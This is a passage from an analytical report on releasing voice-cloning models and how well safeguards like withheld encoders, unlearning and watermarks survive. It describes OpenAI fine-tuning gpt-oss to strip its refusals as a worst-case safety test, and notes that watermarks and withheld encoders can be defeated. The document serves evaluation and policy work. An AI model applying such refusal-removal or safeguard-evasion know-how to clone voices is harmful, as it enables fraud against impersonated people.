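| Mistral's Voxtral TTS (March 2026) | None | Use Mistral's hosted service | CC BY-NC 4.0 |

Kyutai first built its model to produce synthetic speech for Moshi. The full version can clone a voice from a ten-second sample. In Kyutai's comparison, it scored 77.1% for speaker similarity in English, while two commercial ElevenLabs models scored 48.3% and 57.4%. Kyutai says it withholds the voice encoder to ensure that "people's voices are only cloned consensually". It instead offered hundreds of ready-made voices and invited volunteers to add their own. According to Kyutai, the project had received 374 submissions and accepted 228 by February 2026.

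This is a good option for people who want variety, but not for somebody who wants to use their own voice privately. Kyutai releases donated voices into the public domain, so volunteers can't get a copy of their own voice without making it available to everyone.

ByteDance has a similar problem with MegaTTS 3, which it intends mainly for academic use. It lets researchers submit clips of up to 24 seconds and, if a clip is "free from safety issues", posts the resulting voice file alongside its other files. It does not explain what it checks, or how it would know whether the speaker had agreed.

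In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, a user called twpc argues that the missing encoder prevents people from fully using, studying and improving the model, and that an open release would let the community find and fix vulnerabilities. The complaint about research is fair, since nobody outside ByteDance can measure how well the complete system copies voices. The argument about vulnerabilities is weaker, because outsiders can help fix unintended behavior, but the voice encoder is designed to enable cloning.

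Mistral gives no safety reason for leaving voice cloning out of its public weights. *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) advertises cloning from as little as three seconds of speech through Mistral's hosted service, which costs $0.016 per 1,000 characters and lets users record a voice of their own. The public weights come with 20 preset voices, according to Mistral's model card, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*. Anyone who tries to supply a recording gets an error because the encoder is missing, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*.

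Commercial motives would explain this arrangement as well as safety would, though the effect on someone who downloads the model is the same whatever the motive. Mistral released its earlier Voxtral models under a licence that allows commercial use, as Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* points out, and businesses now have to pay for the new one. Mistral attributes the non-commercial terms to the licences of the preset voice recordings.

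The encoder that Mistral withheld makes up roughly 4% of the system, assuming it is half of the codec. Voxtral has about 4 billion parameters, and its codec has about 300 million. Training strengthened voice copying in the rest of the system from start to finish. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports that each pre-training example gave the model a voice sample and a transcript, from which it learned to produce the matching speech. Mistral then used preference training partly to make the copied voices closer to the samples.

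So a model released without its encoder can still be a capable imitator, but it lacks the usual means of being told whom to imitate. Gyeongmin Kim (July 2026) found that withholding the encoder of one such model, from a different developer, had not removed the ability. A program that checks speakers' identities accepted 52% of the recovered voices as the target speaker, compared with 1% of the preset voices. No comparable test of the Kyutai, ByteDance or Mistral releases appears to be public, so it's uncertain how far the finding extends to them.

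### Watermarks and Kyutai's change of course

Kyutai decided against watermarks, hidden signals that mark speech as synthetic, for two reasons. People who download an open model can easily switch the watermark off, and in Kyutai's early experiments, passing the audio once through Mimi, the codec used in Moshi, removed every watermark that existing text-to-speech systems relied on.

The second result is what one would expect of a good codec, because a codec saves space by discarding what listeners won't miss, and a watermark has to be something they won't notice. Kyutai's model card doesn't list the systems tested or give removal rates. OpenAI adds SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to GPT-Live's speech on its own servers, so users can't switch it off. It's unclear from Kyutai's account whether SynthID would survive the codec.

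Kyutai reasoned that restricting cloning would therefore protect people better than marking the results. Six months later, in January 2026, it released Pocket TTS without that restriction. According to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*, the model can clone a voice from any audio sample when it runs on the user's own machine. It has only 100 million parameters, and Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* reports that it runs at about six times real time on an ordinary laptop. Instead of withholding the encoder, Kyutai relies on terms of use that forbid cloning a voice "without explicit and lawful consent", though it has no way to check whether users have that consent.

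Neither page explains the change. It may reflect the availability view, since by 2026 a fraudster had plenty of other programs to choose from. Local cloning also has honest uses that a restricted release can't serve. eWeek's *Meet Pocket TTS* describes how someone with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away the ability to speak, could save their voice on a laptop without sending recordings to a company. With Kyutai's 2025 model, that person would have had to add their voice to a public collection.

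Pocket TTS also shows that one careful release can achieve little by itself. Even if Kyutai TTS still offers some protection, someone who wants to copy a voice can now use Pocket TTS, a smaller model from the same lab.

### How the three approaches compare

| Approach | What it removes | Cost to honest users | Evidence on how well it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning speakers | Copying of the people on a list | Slightly worse copies of others in one model, much worse in another | About 15 minutes of speech per person reversed it, and 1 minute did not |
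| Training on few voices | Possibly the general skill | Little choice of voice, and perhaps less natural speech | Strong for filtered subjects in text, none for voices |
| Withholding the encoder | The usual way to request a new voice | They must pay for cloning, make their voice public or do without | The ability survived in the one model tested |

Withholding the encoder is the best of these measures against a person who uses the model exactly as supplied. It protects everyone from the day of release, including people who have never heard of the model, while unlearning protects only those who ask. It also doesn't affect the quality of the preset voices. Many people who might misuse a voice on impulse will give up when they see an error message.

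Unlearning and withholding the encoder may not stop a more determined person, because both leave a network trained to imitate thousands of people, and the tests so far suggest that this ability can be recovered. Limiting the voices a model learns to produce is the only one of the three methods that limits that training. It is also the most expensive, and developers would have to commit to it before training, when they don't yet know whether the model will be good enough for anyone to misuse.

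The approaches are hard to rank more precisely because researchers have measured them differently. Kim and colleagues tested whether ten known people's voices returned, the text studies tested knowledge of a subject, and Gyeongmin Kim counted how often a verifier accepted a copy. A common test would measure how much speech, computing time and expertise an attacker needs to bring models protected by each method to the same similarity to voices that were not in their training data. It should also include an unprotected cloning model that anyone can download, because a safeguard that takes a week to defeat offers little protection against fraud if an attacker can clone the voice with another model in a minute.

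## What follows for release decisions

How well a developer's safeguards hold up after release depends on whether users get access to a service, the option to fine-tune, part of the model, or the whole model.

### What still works after release

With a hosted product, every safeguard keeps working, including consent checks and output classifiers like GPT-4o's. The company can also fix a fault for all users at once and close the accounts of people who break its rules.

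A company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model keeps the checks that run outside the model, but customers may undo the safety training. They may do this by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless recordings can also weaken refusals. Screening uploads is therefore not enough. The company also needs to test each fine-tuned version before making it available, and to check that the speech it produces is in a voice the customer has permission to use.

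A developer that publishes weights but withholds a part, such as the voice encoder, loses the outside checks and relies on the missing part to prevent voice cloning. A determined user may still be able to clone voices.

Once a developer releases a model's full weights, the only safeguards sure to remain are those trained into the weights, and they last only until somebody changes them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has already released. A developer can still ship a separate safety filter with the model. The framework recommends this even though anyone can switch the filter off, because it prevents some accidents, deters unskilled users and gives honest developers something to build on. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety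 organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open weights. It covers the most capable general-purpose models rather than voice cloning, but releasing the weights removes the same controls from both kinds of model.

For a model that could clone voices before its safety training, the four views lead to different advice:

| Form of release | Hidden-ability view | Hosted-control view | Removal view | Availability view |
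|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted product | Release, but guard the weights as closely as the base model's | Release, and keep measuring how often the checks fail | Release, but remove the ability before any later publication | Release, with enough safeguards to prevent accidents |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Assume that customers can undo the post-training | Test each fine-tuned version and keep the output checks | Offer fine-tuning only on a model without the ability | Allow it unless the model is better than free tools |
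| Open weights, part withheld | Judge the model as if the part were there | Keep cloning on the server and treat the download as unprotected | Release if replacing the part is hard | Don't expect withholding to prevent much fraud |
| Full open weights | Release only if the base model would be safe to publish | Don't release a model that depends on outside checks | Release only if the model lacks the ability | Release if free tools can already do as much |

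The views are nearly the same for hosted products and differ most on full open weights. Much of that disagreement depends on what the model can do after someone deliberately modifies it, and how that compares with the tools people already have. A developer can measure both before release.

A developer can also release a model in stages and learn from each one. Tse and colleagues give the example of Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested it first, hosted access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

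### Testing the worst case

Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss text models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers had usually reported how often the released version of a model refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of what an attacker could turn it into.

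OpenAI researchers imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained OpenAI's open-weight model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further in biology and hacking and compared the results with o3 and three open-weight models from other developers.

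One biology test shows why the extra work matters. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above human experts. On finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, however, the fine-tuned model scored below the experts. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower than o3 on the other three. On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it about matched o3 and beat DeepSeek R1 with web browsing by roughly 3 to 5 points.

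OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach that level in either area. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release.

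OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release, but its comparison with other open models was, if anything, biased against gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. A more serious limit is that the test gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because another team could fine-tune gpt-oss more effectively, and methods will improve while the weights remain in circulation.

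### A worst-case test for voices

A speech version would start the same way. The developer would fine-tune and steer the model as hard as a plausible attacker might, replace any withheld part, and then try to clone people whose voices are not in the training data. Judging the result is harder than scoring a biology test, because a copied voice may have to deceive a machine, a stranger or a relative.

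Speaker similarity is the usual measure, but it can be misleading. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, compared Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS with three older open cloning systems. Listeners heard a real clip from a meeting alongside a clone saying the same words, and picked the one they thought was real. The researchers also calculated a speaker score from 0 to 100, which combines several automatic measures of how alike the two clips sound, and ran a standard detector of synthetic speech:

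| System | Speaker score | Clones that listeners took for real | Clones the detector flagged | Real clips the detector flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, from a speaker embedding | 43.6 | 35.6% | 1% | 17% |
| Qwen3-TTS, from a recording and transcript | 52.2 | 27.0% | 13% | 17% |
| Chatterbox | 24.4 | 9.0% | 24% | 19% |
| XTTS-v2 | 59.4 | 6.0% | 89% | 17% |
| F5-TTS | 64.7 | 1.0% | 36% | 14% |

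F5-TTS had the highest speaker score of the five models but fooled listeners least often. A developer who reported only the speaker score would have called it the most dangerous. The detector was also unreliable, since it flagged real speech more often than it flagged Qwen3-TTS's clones. On air-traffic-control radio, it flagged 99% of the genuine recordings.

The listening test had only three listeners, so the gap between the two Qwen3-TTS versions could be due to chance. The test may also understate how well the clones deceive people, because a fraud victim hears one voice over the phone and has no genuine recording to compare it with. But a victim may know the real person well, while these listeners did not know the speakers.

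A release test should therefore use human listeners as well as similarity scores. Ideally, some listeners would know the speaker, and the test would include telephone-quality audio. It should also report how often a speaker verifier accepts the clones, as Gyeongmin Kim did for a model released without its encoder.

The remaining measurement is cost, including money, time, skill and the amount of speech needed. If W(c) is the best result anyone can get for cost c, measured for example as the share of clones a verifier accepts, then

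added ability at cost c = W_release(c) − W_existing(c)

Suppose an attacker has $200 and a minute of someone's speech. If 60% of the modified release's voice clones pass the verifier, compared with 55% for the best existing tool, the release raises the attacker's success rate by 5 percentage points. If modifying the release takes $200 of fine-tuning and the existing tool is free, the release adds nothing for attackers with less than $200.

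The comparison is fair only if the existing tools get the same treatment as the release. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) report in *Alania-2* that fine-tuning their cloning model for about two minutes on a few minutes of one person's speech raised its speaker similarity from 0.65 to 0.77. Testing an older tool only as supplied would miss this kind of improvement.

Obtaining a model without safeguards can also take the first attacker far more work than it takes everyone else. Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Similarly, people who download PersonaPlex do not need to repeat Nvidia's training.

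### Marginal risk

The formula puts into numbers a general argument about open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the risk to consider is marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, older software or an internet search. A model that can explain something dangerous adds little risk if the explanation is already on Wikipedia.

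"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" breaks the analysis of misuse risk into six steps: name the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defenses, show what risk open models add, assess how easily society could defend against that added risk, and state the assumptions. It applies these steps to seven published studies of misuse and finds six incomplete. The study of voice-cloning scams, by Ovadya and Whittlestone, was clear about the threat and its assumptions but covered the other four steps only in part. That study dates from 2019, before any of the cloning models discussed here.

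Kapoor and colleagues do not treat marginal risk as an argument for releasing everything, though it is sometimes used that way. They conclude that open image models add considerable risk of sexual images made without consent. People could already fake such pictures with Photoshop, but a fine-tuned model lets someone without that skill make pictures of a particular person. They also warn that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen harms.

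Like the image case, voice cloning targets particular people and takes little skill. Unlike in the image case, many free programs could already do it by 2026.

### What Qwen3-TTS added

Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS in January 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. According to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, the model can clone a voice from three seconds of speech and was trained on more than 5 million hours of speech. On the availability view, this release was fairly harmless because people already had other options. In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open cloning systems, including Qwen3-TTS and several that were years older.

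The number of alternatives shows that voice cloning was already available, but not whether the alternatives were as good. In the test by Baroudi and colleagues, listeners mistook Qwen3-TTS's clones for real speech at least three times as often as those of any older system. If the result holds up with more listeners, the model improved on those systems in a way that a count of cloning programs would miss. The test included only three competitors, too few to establish how much the model improved on the best free tool of the time.

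Ease of use matters too. In *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, Willison describes recording himself reading a page from his website, then using a free browser demo to generate new speech in his voice. The larger model is a 4.54-gigabyte download, smaller than many video games. This is good evidence that voice cloning had become easy, but not that Qwen3-TTS made it so.

Qwen3-TTS cannot hold a live conversation by itself, but someone could connect it to a speech recognizer and a language model and hold one in a cloned voice. Alibaba reports that it can begin speaking within 97 milliseconds. The delays in the three programs would add up, though, and the language model would receive only the words, so a speech-to-speech model that cloned voices would probably still be more convincing.

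Testing how well a new model conveys emotion may reveal more added risk than testing its voice quality. Jin and colleagues had voice-cloning models read robocall scripts and ordinary sentences. An AI judge rated the speech as matching the emotion of the text less well on the scam scripts, and the models varied more on them. A caller who pretends to be a frightened relative needs to sound frightened. A new model that did this reliably could add more risk than one that copied a voice slightly more closely, but a speaker-similarity test would not detect the improvement.

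### What the fraud figures can tell

The second step in the framework, existing risk, calls for figures on actual fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints about internet crime:

| Category in 2025 | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.877 billion |
| All complaints that mention AI | $893 million |
| Investment scams involving AI | $632 million |
| Business email scams involving AI | $30 million |
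| "Distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a loved one in trouble | over $5 million |

AI appeared in 22,364 complaints, which made up about 2% of the total and about 4% of the losses. Reported losses from the distress scam, the crime people most often have in mind when they worry about cloned voices, are small compared with the rest.

The true total for voice cloning could be much higher. The FBI also mentions cloned or synthetic voices in other categories, such as fake celebrity endorsements of investments and fake payment requests from executives, but it does not separate these from scams that used AI only to write messages. It says that many victims of investment scams do not realize AI was involved. Other victims never report the crime. Some reported cases may not involve cloning, since a frightened person can mistake an ordinary impersonator for a clone.

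These figures cover the year before Qwen3-TTS was released, so they cannot show what it added. Even a sharp rise in 2026 would not show that Qwen3-TTS was responsible, since other models came out in the same period and the published totals are not broken down by the program used. Investigators sometimes seize scammers' computers, and a count of the cloning software on them would be far more useful for release decisions than another annual total.

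### A baseline that keeps moving

Judging each release against the best existing tool can let small increases in risk add up, even when the measurements are good. Suppose developers agree to publish only models that add less than 2 percentage points to the share of clones a verifier accepts. After ten successive releases, the share could have risen by almost 20 points, although every model passed. Tse and colleagues raise the same concern about open models in general and recommend that developers regularly review the cumulative trend.

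Voice-cloning models are improving so quickly that a model that would have been a large advance in January 2026 could look like a small one by July. That month, *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reported a comparison on noisy voice samples, the kind a fraudster might take from a video or voicemail. Qwen3-TTS, then six months old, scored 65.61% for speaker similarity, while Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS scored 76.14% and dots.tts 76.69%. The figures come from the developer of one of the models, but they put a competitor slightly ahead.

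One remedy is to compare a release with both today's best free tool and the best one available on a fixed date, such as two years earlier. The first comparison shows what a single release adds. The second shows the combined effect of all releases since that date, for which no developer is responsible under the usual comparison.

### Taking back a release, and keeping one back

A developer can do little after publishing a voice-cloning model, as Microsoft found with VibeVoice. Microsoft released this text-to-speech model, which could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among up to four speakers, on August 25, 2025, and removed the text-to-speech code on September 5. It explained on its *VibeVoice* page that people had used the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not say what they had done.

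By the time Microsoft removed VibeVoice's code, people already had copies that the company could not recall. Jin and colleagues were able to include the model in their 2026 comparison. Microsoft has disabled the online demonstration, but its page still links to the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter speech model. Removing the code made the model less convenient for newcomers but did nothing to stop the people whose misuse had prompted the decision.

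Microsoft knew of the danger and warned about impersonation and fraud on the page, but a warning does not restrain anyone who intends to commit them. A staged release to a limited group might have revealed the misuse while the company could still stop it.

By contrast, PatientDesk AI, which makes telephone assistants, withholds the weights of Alania-2, a Turkish text-to-speech model it described in November 2026. The company sells voice cloning as a hosted service. Every customer must state that the speaker has consented, and the company stores the statement with the voice.

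For its closest voice copies, which require fine-tuning, PatientDesk AI checks that the speaker is present. The person has 15 minutes to read aloud a sentence chosen at random from about three million. One program checks the words and another compares the voice with the uploaded recordings. In a test with 13 people, the voice comparison wrongly rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and wrongly accepted 0.45% of readings by somebody else.

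Those impostors spoke in their own voices, which are easier to reject than a good clone. The company blocks its service from generating any sentence currently used as a consent check, but it cannot stop someone from generating that sentence with a different program. An open cloning model can therefore weaken the consent checks of companies uninvolved in its release. A marginal-risk assessment limited to what the new model's own users can do would omit this effect.

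The less exact clones, which need only a short recording, have no live check. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that the customer's statement is the only safeguard against misuse. They also do not yet watermark the audio. The service labels each response as AI-generated in its headers, the technical information sent with a file, so the label can be lost when someone saves the audio by itself.

These are real gaps, and in one respect Alania-2's safeguards are weaker than OpenAI's, which require a recorded consent statement for any voice cloned from a recording. But PatientDesk AI plans to add a watermark and live checks for the quick clones, and when it does, they will apply to every customer. Microsoft cannot add such safeguards to the copies of VibeVoice already in circulation. However, keeping Alania-2's weights closed means that outsiders cannot study them or run the model privately,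 which matters to researchers and to anyone who would rather not send a voice recording to a company.

### Legal duties in the European Union

In the European Union, some of these choices are no longer voluntary. The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes two that apply directly to voice cloning. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio must mark the output in a machine-detectable form, and those who use such systems to make deepfakes of real people must disclose that the content is artificial.

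Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to start marking their output, so the marking duty now covers them too. The December deadline was the only extension the EU granted for Article 50 when it amended the Act in June, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*. A code of practice describes ways to comply, and companies that sign it can rely on its measures as evidence that they comply (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

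A hosted service can meet the marking duty fairly easily by watermarking all speech before it leaves the server. A developer that publishes weights can build in a watermark too, but users can easily remove it, as Kyutai pointed out. The Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts free and open-source systems from many of its requirements but not from those in Article 50. It is less clear how the duty applies to someone who publishes only weights, which another person then builds into a working system.

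Article 50 deals with whether people can find out that speech is synthetic. It does not forbid the release of a cloning model or require developers to check for consent. The article should help platforms and journalists identify fakes made with ordinary commercial tools. It will do less for someone who answers a call in a relative's cloned voice, because the caller will not disclose the deception and the listener cannot hear a watermark.
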